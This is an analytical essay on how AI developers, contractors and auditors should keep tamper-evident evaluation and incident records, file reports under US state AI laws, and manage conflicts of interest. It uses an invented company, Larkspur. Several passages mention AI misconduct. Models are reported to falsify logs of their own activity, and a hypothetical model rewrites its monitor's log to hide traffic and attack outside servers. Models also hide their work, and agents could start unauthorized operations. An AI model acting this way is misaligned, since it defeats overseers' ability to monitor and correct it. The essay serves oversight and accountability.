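These cases suggest that four kinds of organization could plausibly compile a record. Each has its own blind spots and reasons to leave things out.

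| Compiler | What it can see | What it has to lose | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model version, safeguards, prompts, transcripts, what staff knew and when | Sales, a release date, its legal position | Unflattering runs, ignored warnings, anything only the contractor logged |
| Contractor that runs the test environment | Server and network logs, configuration, the same fault across several customers | Contracts with a handful of large customers | Its own errors, other customers' incidents |
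| Embedded outsider, who works inside the developer | Whatever the developer agrees to show, plus interviews with staff | Future access | Subjects the agreement excludes, passages the developer redacts |
| Government institute | Everything about its own tests, much less about the developer's | Developers' cooperation, its reputation | Its own mistakes, secret or commercially sensitive details |

An embedded outsider can get close to the evidence without working for the company, but the company can still limit what they see and publish. Under METR's arrangement with Anthropic, six METR staff are to have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. User data, legal matters and the design of the models are off limits. Anthropic cannot block publication, but it can require redactions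 in a few categories agreed in advance. In a separate METR study of how fast Anthropic's AI development is accelerating, redactions limited how much detail METR could give in its estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

The bigger objection is practical, because six people can investigate an incident but cannot write up hundreds of thousands of runs. If they tried, they would also be reviewing their own work, which would make them much less useful as checkers. A government institute would have similar trouble with the volume, and it sees little of developers' private testing. A contractor knows its own servers well, but it may not know which safeguards the developer had switched on or how the developer's staff interpreted the results.

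It is probably best for the developer to compile the record and for the contractor to keep a separate log, which goes into the file unedited. The file would then contain both Irregular's logs and Anthropic's transcripts, so any disagreement between them would be visible. An evaluator that runs a test on its own systems, as AISI did, should compile the record of that test and give the developer a copy. The developer needs the copy because the state reporting duties fall on it. The Illinois text, for example, requires a developer to report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier ...", with no exception for incidents on someone else's computers.

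This leaves the developer, which has the most at stake, in charge of most of the record. Outsiders can accept that only if the developer must compile the record in a way that makes omissions and later changes hard to hide.

### A record that others can check

Routine steps could have prevented most of the trouble at Larkspur, the invented company whose contractor lost 40 of 200 test runs in a server crash.

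Larkspur would first register a plan for the test before running it. The plan would list the 40 tasks, the five attempts at each, the prompts, the scoring rules and the 50 per cent threshold for extra safeguards. Without a plan, staff could run the test in several ways and keep only the most reassuring score, and nobody reading the file would know. Testers sometimes discover halfway through that a task is broken, so they could change the plan by adding a dated amendment with a reason and leaving the original in place. The plan can stay confidential as long as an outsider can later confirm when Larkspur wrote it.

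The software should log each run when it starts and again when it ends, including runs that fail or staff abandon. A system that logged only finished runs would have no record of a run that crashed. If the software logged each run at the start, Larkspur's file would show 200 runs but only 160 transcripts.

Each entry also has to show the conditions of the run. SC Media recommends a dated record of the test environment's version, the actual network access, the permitted targets, the model and safeguard settings, whether the run shared services with other customers, and an identifier for the stored evidence. The record of network access should come from a measurement. Anthropic wrongly stated in its prompts that there was no internet access, so a log that copied the prompt would have repeated the mistake. If the software had tried to reach an outside website before each run and logged the result,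 it would have caught the fault on the first day.

These details let a contractor that discovers a fault in one version of its environment search for every run that used that version. SC Media says customers should have a contractual right to demand this search, and to be told about a serious fault in an environment they used even if another customer's test revealed it. Without these details, someone has to reconstruct the history by hand from logs that may no longer exist.

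Reporting deadlines depend on recorded times, so every machine should take its time from the same trusted clock. An incident record should note when the event occurred and when each person first saw the evidence. The file on the suspicious transcript should include both 3 March, when Larkspur found it, and 24 March, when Larkspur explained it.

Staff who run a test should be able to add entries to the log but not change or delete them. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, reports that models have falsified records of their own activity, so developers must keep logs where the model cannot write.

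Mistakes will still get into the file. Each correction should leave the original in place and state what was wrong, who found the error and when, and which conclusions it affects. Anthropic's July account includes a small correction, a note dated 3 August about the wrong name for an OpenAI test. Anthropic published a much larger correction, which added the fourth incident, in a separate document. Anyone who had relied on the July figure would have had to find that document to learn that the figure had changed.

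### How a hash chain reveals changes

Rules against editing work only if people obey them, and the administrator of a computer system can usually change anything on it. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that serves as its fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, but changing even one letter produces a completely different one. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the fingerprint is 64 characters long, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one.

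Suppose Larkspur's log has these three entries about one of its lost runs. The fingerprints are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Text | What goes into the calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, run 96 started | Entry 1 | 8f3a |
| 2 | 10:40, server crashed, transcript of run 96 lost | 8f3a and entry 2 | c21d |
| 3 | 11:15, run 96 scored as a failure | c21d and entry 3 | 57be |

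The software makes the chain as follows.

1. It calculates the fingerprint of entry 1, which is 8f3a.
2. It joins 8f3a to the text of entry 2 and calculates the fingerprint of the two together, c21d.
3. It joins c21d to the text of entry 3 and gets 57be.
4. It immediately sends 57be to someone outside Larkspur, such as the auditor, who stores it with the time of arrival.

If H is the hash function, eₙ is the text of entry n and hₙ is its fingerprint, then h₁ = H(e₁), and each later fingerprint is hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ), where ‖ means joining the two texts. The final fingerprint therefore depends on every entry.

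Months later, an employee wants run 96 to look like an ordinary failure and changes entry 2 to "10:40, run 96 ended". When the auditor repeats the calculation, entry 1 still gives 8f3a, but entry 2 now gives e904. Since e904 is used in the next step, entry 3 gives 1a76 even though nobody touched its text. The auditor has 57be on file, so she knows someone has altered the log. Deleting entry 2 would also change the final fingerprint.

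The outside copy is essential because, if Larkspur kept all the fingerprints itself, the employee could recalculate them after the edit and leave no visible break in the chain. How often the company sends them out also matters, because anyone can rewrite entries made since the last one was sent. With her single fingerprint, the auditor can tell that something changed, but she would need the earlier fingerprints or a copy of the log to find the altered entry.

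Sending fingerprints is safer than sending the records, because nobody can reconstruct a transcript from a fingerprint such as 57be. A thief who broke into the auditor's systems would learn nothing about the test. Outside evaluators do face this risk. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and ran up a large bill, and in May others probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes that neither group reached sensitive information.

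A matching fingerprint proves that the log has not changed since the auditor received it, and that the entries existed by then. It cannot show that the entries were true or that the events happened at the times written in them. If the software had recorded the crash as a normal failure from the start, the chain would preserve that error.

A chain also can't show that the log is complete. Larkspur could run the test again with better prompts on a machine outside the logging system, see the model pass 50 per cent, and leave the result out. The auditor would still find every fingerprint in order. She could discover the extra runs only from evidence that Larkspur doesn't control, such as the contractor's server logs or a bill for computing time.

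### How long to keep the records

The Illinois General Assembly requires a large developer to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. When a developer redacts a document that the law requires it to publish, it must keep the redacted information for five years, regardless of how long the model stays in use.

Suppose Larkspur releases a model with a redacted transparency report in March 2028 and withdraws the model in March 2031. Larkspur would have to keep the audit report until March 2036. If the five-year retention period for the redacted passages starts at publication, Larkspur could delete them in March 2033. From then until March 2036, an investigator could read the auditor's conclusions but perhaps not the full text of the transparency report the auditor had checked.

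Neither rule covers the transcripts and logs behind a test. The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but that doesn't help if the company has already deleted them. It would be simpler to keep the evaluation and incident records for as long as the audit report that relies on them.

Keeping hundreds of millions of transcripts for a long time is expensive. It is also a security risk, since a transcript of a real break-in may contain the victim's passwords and customer data. A developer could remove such details once the victim has dealt with the damage, and log what it removed and why. The reason to keep the rest is that faults can take a long time to surface. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, it would probably still be reporting three incidents, because it didn't find the January attack until August.

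## Filing the record and whether a vendor can do it

Filing an incident report can mean condensing thousands of pages of logs into half a page and getting it to the state on time. Companies in other regulated industries pay outside firms to do much of this work, and an AI developer without a compliance department might want to do the same. None of the new AI laws clearly allows or forbids this. A vendor can probably send the report, but the developer remains liable for its contents and for any delay.

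### What the laws provide

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) requires the "frontier developer" to report, as do the Illinois act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the FRONTIER Act bill. Neither the three state laws nor the bill's sections on developers' reports have a provision on filing through an agent. Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which links to California's reporting portal, invites reports from "members of the public and frontier developers" but doesn't mention lawyers, vendors or other representatives.

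This gap probably means that a developer may have a vendor file the report. Under ordinary agency law, a company can usually authorize an outsider to do what an employee could do for it, unless a statute requires someone to act in person. None of these laws requires that for an incident report. But agency law also treats the vendor's conduct as the developer's own, so if the vendor forgets to send a report, the developer has failed to report.

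The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act lets an independent verification organization subcontract part of an assessment. The organization stays fully responsible for the result, and the subcontractor takes on the same obligations for its share of the work. The bill has no similar clause for developers. A court could take this to mean that developers must file for themselves, or that ordinary agency law is enough. Adding a sentence on whether a vendor may file on a developer's behalf would remove the doubt.

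Agencies could also settle whether a vendor can file. New York's new office has general power to make rules under the RAISE Act, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce set formats and procedures for submissions. The agencies in California and Illinois must set up reporting mechanisms, so either could add a field asking who is filing and on whose authority.

All four texts also let members of the public report incidents. Hugging Face could probably have reported the July attack to California without waiting for OpenAI, and a contractor that runs tests could do the same. However, officials must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review reports from the public. If a vendor files in its own name without making clear whom it represents, officials might not have to review the report, and the client's duty could remain unmet.

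The public route has other weaknesses. The form includes a question about whether the incident was connected with the developer's internal use of a model, and an outsider may not know the answer. The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois cover employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but probably not a contractor's staff. A contractor may also have signed a confidentiality agreement that discourages it from reporting.

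### Which parts a vendor can take over

Filing involves six tasks: noticing the event, judging whether it qualifies, drafting the report, attesting to it, submitting it, and amending it later. The tasks require very different amounts of inside knowledge.

Submitting the record is the least demanding step. A vendor can track deadlines, log in to each portal, send the approved text and store the receipts. From 1 January 2027, as Levi and colleagues note, large developers in Illinois must file a disclosure statement and renew it every year. It contains the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three points of contact. New York requires a similar statement every two years. These routine filings suit a vendor especially well, because a paralegal could prepare either one from company records. The work still needs care, because both states can charge $1,000 for each day that a developer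 leaves the statement unfiled or fails to correct false information in it.

Drafting is harder to outsource. A good outside writer can produce a clear account, but only from the facts the developer supplies. Suppose Larkspur tells its vendor that a model "briefly reached an external host". The vendor could polish the sentence without learning that the host belonged to a hospital. The vendor should work from the incident record, and someone who investigated the event should check the draft against that record.

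Judging whether an event qualifies depends even more on what the developer's staff know. For example, a vendor can read the transcript of a model hiding its work, but the event would not count if Larkspur was deliberately testing for deception, and the transcript may not show whether it was. The people who designed the test would know. An outside lawyer can help by explaining what the legal test means, but the developer has to supply the facts and make the decision.

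A contractor running the test environment can notice an event as it happens, and may notice it before the developer does. Timely reporting therefore depends more on that contractor than on a filing vendor that receives documents after the event.

Amending a report is the easiest task to neglect. In all three states, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one, so none of the reporting provisions clearly requires it to correct the original, although the ban on misleading statements might require a correction in some cases. First accounts change, as Anthropic's did, and a vendor paid for each submission may have closed its file by then. The developer should make one employee responsible for comparing every later correction in the incident record with the report already sent.

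### Who answers for a false or late report

None of the four texts requires an officer of the developer to sign an incident report or a quarterly summary of risk from internal use. The Illinois General Assembly requires the lead auditor to sign the yearly audit report. The FRONTIER Act would go further and require the lead partner of a verification organization to certify that an assessment report is accurate and omits nothing material. The partner would have to certify this after reading only what the developer chose to keep, yet the developer, which knows much more about an incident, would not have to make a comparable certification about its own report.

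The developer can be liable even without a signature, because the state bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still apply. A report of a critical safety incident would usually contain statements about that risk, and sending it through a vendor should not change the developer's liability.

The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith could matter a great deal when a vendor is involved. Suppose the vendor wrongly writes that Larkspur's model reached no outside systems, and nobody at Larkspur reads the draft. Larkspur may have acted in good faith, but it would struggle to show that filing an unread report was reasonable. It would have a better defence if its staff had approved a correct draft and the vendor had then attached an old version. But the exception applies only to the ban on false statements, so it does not excuse a report that arrives late or lacks required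 information.

The FRONTIER Act's narrower ban covers only inaccurate statements that a developer knowingly makes in a transparency report, so it would not cover a false incident report. The general federal crime of knowingly making a false statement to the government would still apply.

None of these laws creates a penalty for the vendor. Suppose Larkspur pays a vendor $60,000 a year under a contract that limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. The vendor misses an Illinois deadline, and a court imposes the maximum $1 million for a first violation. Larkspur could recover at most $60,000 and would bear the other $940,000. Penalties under the federal bill could be higher, because each day that a violation continues counts separately. A report five days late could bring a penalty of up to $5 million, and any frontier developer could face it, not just a large one.

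A New York provision leaves large developers free to assert that another person or entity is responsible for harm resulting from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. This could encourage arguments about blame, though it may be fair when a contractor's faulty network caused the damage. The provision concerns responsibility for the harm and gives no defence for failing to report the incident.

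A signature from a senior employee would make responsibility clearer. Larkspur's head of safety could state that she has read the incident record, that the company has asked the contractor for its logs, that the report matches the evidence and that she knows of no material omissions. She could also sign the latest fingerprint from the record's hash chain, which would show which version she relied on. If that version contained a warning, she couldn't easily claim later that the warning had arrived after she signed.

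Staff may know very little during the first 72 hours, so an officer required to sign the filing might delay it or remove every uncertain detail for fear of signing something false. The first signature should therefore cover only what the company knows at that time, and the filing should list the open questions. A fuller certification could follow with the final account.

### Three ways other fields handle delegation

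Two long-established US systems and a newer European one show how a law could treat filing vendors. They place responsibility differently.

| Model | What the outside firm does | Who answers to the authority | Likely effect on AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities filing agent | Sends documents on the company's behalf | The company, whose representatives sign | The developer signs and the vendor transmits |
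| Contract research organization in US drug trials | Takes over duties listed in a written agreement | The organization for those duties, the sponsor for the rest | The state could act against a vendor that missed a deadline |
| Authorised representative under the EU AI Act | Checks that the provider has met its duties, keeps documents, deals with the AI Office | The provider keeps its own duties; the representative has tasks of its own | A vendor that believed the developer was breaking the law would have to resign and tell the authority |

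**Securities filings.** Companies file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) through an electronic system called EDGAR. The SEC's *EDGAR Filer Access and Account Management* (2024) changed the rules for access to it. A company normally appoints at least two account administrators, who must confirm its account details every year and can delegate filing authority to an agent, according to Gibson Dunn's *EDGAR Next*. The company's administrators can also withdraw that authority, and the agent needs authorized administrators of its own, according to Securities Law Blog's *SEC Adopts New EDGAR Rules* (2024).

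If a vendor submits a filing, the people named as signatories must still sign for it themselves. Under the rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, each person whose typed name appears as a signature must sign a separate document adopting that signature before or at the time of filing, and the company must keep the document for five years. The chief executive and chief financial officer also certify each quarterly and annual report. Among other things, they certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood or misleading omission.

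Securities rules have lighter sign-off requirements for urgent reports. A public company must disclose a cyberattack on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that the attack is material. An authorized person signs the form, but the two executives who certify the company's quarterly reports don't have to certify it. This supports requiring only a signature on an AI developer's first notice and a full certification later.

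California or New York could copy the account system cheaply. Larkspur's administrators would authorize a vendor, the head of safety would sign, and the portal would record which firm submitted the report. If Larkspur dismissed the vendor, it could cut off the vendor's access the same day.

The sponsor of a drug trial is the company or person responsible for it. Section 312.52 of the US Food and Drug Administration's rules lets a sponsor transfer some or all of its duties to a contract research organization. If the sponsor transfers only some, a written document must describe each one, and the sponsor keeps any duty the document omits. A contract research organization that fails to perform a duty it took on faces the same regulatory action as a sponsor would.

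The same arrangement in AI would give the vendor a strong reason to meet deadlines. But Larkspur can't create it by contract today, because a private agreement doesn't give Illinois the power to fine the vendor. The comparison also fits a filing vendor poorly, because a research organization often runs the trial and holds its data, while a filing vendor may hold only what its client emails to it. The contractor that hosts the tests would be a closer match, since it could take on a legal duty to watch its network and report what it sees.

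Under Article 54 of the EU's AI Act, most providers based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before they put a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documents and met its other duties, including incident reporting where that applies. It keeps the documents for ten years after the model goes on the market and answers requests from the AI Office. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why.

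Under an American version of Article 54, if Larkspur told its filing vendor to withhold an incident that plainly qualified for reporting, the vendor would have to resign and inform the state. But this rule would give Larkspur a reason to show the vendor as little as possible, and a vendor with few clients might persuade itself that it had seen nothing suspicious.

The subcontracting clause in the FRONTIER Act suggests a better arrangement than any of these alone. A developer could delegate a task and remain fully responsible for it, while the vendor would also answer to the authority for its part. Combined with an officer's signature, this would avoid the main danger of the drug-trial model, which is that a sponsor hands over a duty and stops paying attention to it.

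### When the contractor sees the event first

In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour period can start when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Neither law specifies whether a contractor's knowledge counts as the developer's.

Suppose a contractor is running a hacking test for Larkspur in March 2027. One of its engineers finds that the model has rewritten the log that Larkspur's monitoring system reads, and has used the resulting gap in monitoring to attack outside servers. Assume these facts are enough for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. The contractor spends 30 hours investigating before it tells Larkspur.

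| Event or deadline | Time |
|---|---|
| Contractor finds the altered log | Monday 1 March, 09:00 |
| Contractor calls Larkspur and sends the evidence | Tuesday 2 March, 15:00 |
| Deadline if the contractor's knowledge counts as Larkspur's | Thursday 4 March, 09:00 |
| Deadline if only Larkspur's own knowledge counts | Friday 5 March, 15:00 |

The Friday deadline fits the wording best because both laws refer to the developer learning the facts. On that reading, Larkspur has 72 hours from the contractor's call.

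Agency law offers a serious argument for Thursday, because what an agent learns within the scope of its work can count as known to the company that hired it. Whether that applies here depends partly on the contract. The argument is weak if the contractor only rents out servers, but much stronger if Larkspur hired it to watch for incidents. Hiring a contractor to do that could therefore start the clock before Larkspur itself learns of an incident. In this case, Larkspur would have only 42 hours left when it heard the news.

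A reading that ignored contractors altogether would give companies an incentive to delay receiving their contractors' findings. Larkspur could agree to have its contractor send findings once a month, and the state would wait weeks for information the contractor already had. A regulator could answer that a company shouldn't benefit from arranging to be ignorant, but writing a rule about contractors in advance would be easier.

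A vague warning makes it harder to tell when the 72 hours began. If the contractor's Tuesday message mentioned only "unusual traffic" and the log arrived at 11:00 on Wednesday, Larkspur could argue that it had until 11:00 on Saturday. The argument would be weaker if the message was alarming enough that a careful company would have asked for the log at once. New York's other trigger, a determination that an incident has occurred, doesn't help Larkspur much. By the time it made a formal decision on Thursday, it would already have learned the relevant facts, and a cautious company would count from when it learned them.

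The delay matters most when lives are at risk and the 24-hour deadline applies. If the contractor's discovery counted as Larkspur's, that deadline would have passed at 09:00 on Tuesday, six hours before Larkspur knew anything. If it didn't count, Larkspur would technically meet the deadline even if the police heard nothing until Wednesday afternoon.

A contract can make most of this dispute irrelevant. It should require the contractor to call a named person, available day and night, within two hours of the first sign of a possible incident, without waiting to decide whether the event meets the legal definition. In the example, Larkspur would get the call by 11:00 on Monday. The two possible deadlines would then be two hours apart, and Larkspur could use the earlier one.

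The contractor should also send the raw logs with its first notice, preserve the affected machines and record when each of its employees saw the evidence. If someone may be in immediate danger, it should be free to call the police itself. The contract should leave it free to use the state's public reporting channel too, in case Larkspur does nothing. Developers may dislike that term, but without it the contract could bar the only witness outside the company from speaking.

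### Is a filing vendor worth having?

The best case for vendors is that they can handle routine work. A large developer covered by all three state laws, on the normal three-month schedule, would send 12 summaries of internal-use risk a year, four to each state. It would also have to renew disclosure statements and, from 2028, deliver an Illinois audit report. One incident could require reports to California, New York and two offices in Illinois. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), calls New York's rules "another unique state standard". A specialist would know how the states' rules differ and could have someone ready to file on weekends.

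Vendors could also make reports easier to compare. If several developers used the same fields for model version, network access and time of detection, officials could spot a fault that affected more than one company. The agencies could get the same benefit for every developer by putting those fields on the official form.

A basic incident report requires very little, and someone who understands the event could write one in an hour. Small developers seem to need help with filing the most, since the reporting duty covers them and they may have no lawyer who knows these laws. But the state fines for missing a report don't apply to them, so they have the weakest financial reason to pay for that help.

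Developers may come to need vendors less, because all three state laws let officials accept compliance with a suitable federal reporting standard in place of the state's own rules. Developers might then need to write only one report, though they would still have to send New York a copy when they file it federally.

The main risk is that vendors will rely on templates. A vendor might write, "During testing, a model engaged in unauthorized network activity. The company contained the activity and is reviewing its safeguards." Those two sentences could describe the attack on Hugging Face, the malicious package that a Claude model uploaded, or the smaller incident in which Larkspur's model opened a staff server. An official who received all three reports would not know which to investigate first.

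An engineer who had worked on the incident might write: "A model rewrote the log our monitor reads, and we lost sight of its traffic for six hours. It reached two outside servers. We do not know yet whether it copied any data." This is hardly longer, and it gives an official several questions to ask. A vendor could write this too, but would need access to the engineer, and the vendor's lawyers might prefer the safer version.

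Using a vendor also gives another company sensitive material. State officials must restrict access to summaries of internal-use risk, and incident reports are exempt from public-records laws, but neither rule prevents a break-in at the vendor. The vendor should receive only what it needs for the filing and delete its working copies after the developer has stored them with the incident record.

The sensible arrangement for Larkspur would limit the vendor to tracking deadlines, preparing the disclosure statements, and formatting and submitting the reports. Larkspur's investigators would write the description of each incident, and its head of safety would decide whether the incident qualified and sign the report. The vendor could suggest changes to the wording, but Larkspur would have to approve each one and keep the earlier draft, so that an auditor could later check whether an edit had replaced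 a specific fact with a vague phrase before the report went to the state.

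## How conflicts of interest arise

Larkspur's filing vendor might offer to audit the company's records as well. It already knows the files, so it would probably charge less than a new firm and finish sooner. But it would be checking its own reports for a client it hoped to keep, which would give it an incentive to find nothing wrong, even if all its staff were honest.

A conflict of interest is a standing incentive to judge wrongly, and it exists whether or not anyone acts on it. Bias is an actual lean in someone's judgement, which that person may not notice. Fraud is deliberate deception. Suppose an auditor gets 40 per cent of her income from Larkspur, the company she audits. She has a conflict from the day she signs the contract, and she would still have it if she reported every gap in the records. If she finds 160 transcripts where there should be 200 and persuades herself that the missing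 ones don't matter, she is biased. If she writes that she counted 200, she commits fraud.

Outsiders can establish a conflict of interest from contracts, accounts and employment histories. To prove bias, they would need to know what an unbiased auditor would have concluded from evidence they usually can't see. Rules on independence therefore mostly target conflicts. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that financial ties can weaken scrutiny even without fraud, and cites research on financial auditing in which such incentives biased findings in management's favour.

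### Where the incentives come from

The most familiar conflict arises when developers hire their own verifiers. Larkspur chooses its auditor, pays her and decides whether to hire her again. A fixed fee doesn't solve this because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, she may still expect future work to depend on a favourable report. The developer's choice can distort results even if no auditor changes a finding. If ten firms honestly differ in strictness and developers hire only the three most lenient, the published audits will be lenient too.

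Relying on one client for a large share of fees can also threaten a verifier's independence. In other fields, a common benchmark for this threat is 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. A firm that specialises in frontier AI might struggle to keep each client below that level because there are so few developers. With five equal clients, it would get 20 per cent of its fees from each.

Self-review is a problem even when no money is involved. Someone who checks her own work has to admit to any mistake she reports. She is also likely to miss the same mistake twice, because she brings the same assumptions to the review. The engineer who wrote Larkspur's scoring script thought it reasonable to count a missing run as a failure, and would probably think so again when reviewing the script.

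If a verifier sells other services to the developer it audits, the developer can pressure it by letting a consulting contract lapse without explanation, which attracts less attention than dismissing an auditor. The verifier may also have to judge its own advice. Irregular (2025) describes its business as both assessing advanced models and defining the security frameworks for deploying them safely. A firm that did both for one developer would be badly placed to audit that developer's safeguards.

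A verifier who owns shares in an AI developer has a direct financial interest in the result, since an unfavourable audit could reduce the shares' value. Many experts own shares in AI companies because they used to work for one, and they often can't sell them at short notice. A verifier's own investors can also create a conflict. RunSybil, a start-up whose AI agents hack companies' software to find weaknesses, raised $40 million in March 2026. *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI's first security hire* (Goldman, 2026) lists a fund run by Anthropic and Menlo Ventures among the investors. RunSybil would be testing one of its own backers if Anthropic hired it for a security check, and its founder's former employer if OpenAI did.

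People also move between verifiers and developers. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that the few people with the right skills often get lucrative job offers from the companies they would audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to avoid upsetting its managers. An auditor who used to work there may feel loyal or resentful, or may have to review decisions she helped to make.

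A verifier that takes no money from a developer may still depend on its goodwill. The verifier needs internal documents, staff interviews and early access to models, and in a voluntary system the developer can refuse all of them next time.

Some conflicts of interest give verifiers a reason to be harsh. A competitor that tests Larkspur's model gains if the result is bad. A group that campaigns for stricter rules can use an alarming finding to win support and donations. But campaigners can also have a reason to be lenient if they need developers to volunteer for pilot audits, because a damaging first report could deter the next company.

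### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Several of these conflicts occurred together at Enron, a Houston energy company that filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Enron had used partnerships to keep large debts off its balance sheet. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, the company's own investigators found that the partnerships seemed "designed to accomplish favorable financial statement results", with no genuine economic purpose.

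Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron's accounts. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, criticized the board for letting Andersen provide internal audit and consulting services while serving as the outside auditor. Andersen had also earned $5.7 million for work that included advice on how to account for Enron's partnerships, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002).

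Andersen's auditors could hardly reject the accounting for the partnerships without admitting that their own firm had given bad advice. Andersen's internal audit work for Enron caused a similar problem, because an outside auditor is supposed to judge whether a company's internal checks are reliable. Staff had also moved between the companies, including Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, who had worked at Andersen.

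A limit on revenue from one client would not have exposed the problem. Enron's $52 million in fees was roughly 0.6 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion a year, far below the usual benchmark. The pressure was much greater on the Houston office and on David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, whose career depended largely on that client. Andersen's partners discussed in February 2001 whether to keep Enron, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it.

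Enron's investigators concluded that Andersen had probably failed in its professional duties, but that doesn't prove the consulting fees were the reason. The Congressional Research Service (2002) still treated it as an open question whether the consulting had compromised Andersen's independence. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. That is plausible, but the audit alone was worth $25 million a year, so Andersen would have had a strong reason to please Enron even without the consulting.

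Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, which bars a public company's auditor from selling that client several other services. The auditor cannot:

- keep the company's books or design its financial information systems;
- value its assets or do its actuarial work;
- run its internal audit;
- act as its manager or recruiter;
- act as its broker, investment adviser or investment banker;
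- give it legal advice, or expert services unrelated to the audit.

Congress did not stop companies from paying their auditors, and an auditor can still do tax work for a company if the company's audit committee approves it in advance. However, the partner in charge must leave the audit after five years, and a firm cannot audit a company if one of the company's top executives worked on that audit for the firm in the previous year.

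A similar rule for AI would prevent Larkspur's auditor from compiling Larkspur's evaluation records, designing its logging system or running its internal safety reviews. The auditor could still check all three for a different developer, as long as it had not worked on them.

### Four hard cases

A vendor that audits records it filed has the clearest conflict of interest among these cases. Even if the vendor only formats and submits reports, it would be checking its own work, because an auditor has to check whether the approved version reached the state on time. Giving the audit to a separate team in the same firm would help only a little, because the firm would still lose money and be embarrassed if that team found a mistake. Larkspur can avoid the conflict cheaply by hiring a different firm for the audit.

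Irregular's role after the summer's incidents was more difficult. It had run the test environment that was wrongly connected to the internet, so nobody could investigate properly without its logs and engineers. But it had reasons to report few incidents, describe its own mistake as minor and avoid embarrassing its customers.

Some of Irregular's choices fit those incentives. It refused to say whether there had been other incidents, wrote that the public disclosures did not describe "materially separate incidents", and timed its account to follow its customers' statements. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that incidents with the same cause can still be separate incidents. He also warned that Irregular's statement that it had found no evidence of breaches of its customers'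 systems could mislead readers, because those customers were the AI developers and the models had attacked other companies.

There may be innocent explanations, since Irregular's audit was still under way and its contracts may have required confidentiality. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right, so a contractor in this position should give evidence to the investigation and let someone else write the conclusions. OpenAI instead passed on Irregular's own finding of no known impact beyond the affected site's data. The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incentive after the incident in its own tests, but it committed to an independent review.

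METR shows how a non-profit can avoid taking developers' money and still depend on them. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, but they give it large amounts of free model use. It now refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* had described a looser rule, under which METR was open to gifts from lab employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. The ban doesn't cover everyone with a financial stake in AI. METR has received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic.

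METR's bigger conflict of interest comes from its need for access to AI companies. In early 2026, it assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how the need for good relationships with the companies affected the work. Any company could have dropped out without the public learning of it. METR objected only to redactions it thought fairly important, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

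This candour helps readers decide how much weight to give each part of the report. Because METR had a reason to go easy on the companies, a criticism in the report is stronger evidence than the lack of one. METR still concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small unauthorized operations, though not ones that would be hard to shut down. The first part of that conclusion is more credible because it went against METR's incentive. The second part suits the companies better, so the evidence for it deserves closer scrutiny.

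The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes audits of frontier AI, has conflicts of interest that could bias it in different directions. Its founder, Miles Brundage, spent seven years at OpenAI. Kahn reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage names most of the donors, including the foundation Coefficient Giving and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer. Current and former employees of frontier developers also gave money, and five developers offered free use of their models.

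Employees who own shares would benefit from lenient audits, though people who donate to a campaign for audits probably want tougher ones. The insurer has a commercial interest in audits becoming common. Brundage told Kahn that the company supports AVERI because audits can check compliance with standards the company is writing. Two of its employees also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper led by Brundage that describes insurers as "natural principals for auditing services". The argument for involving insurers may well be right, since they lose money when they misjudge a risk, but readers should know that an insurer's employees helped to make it.

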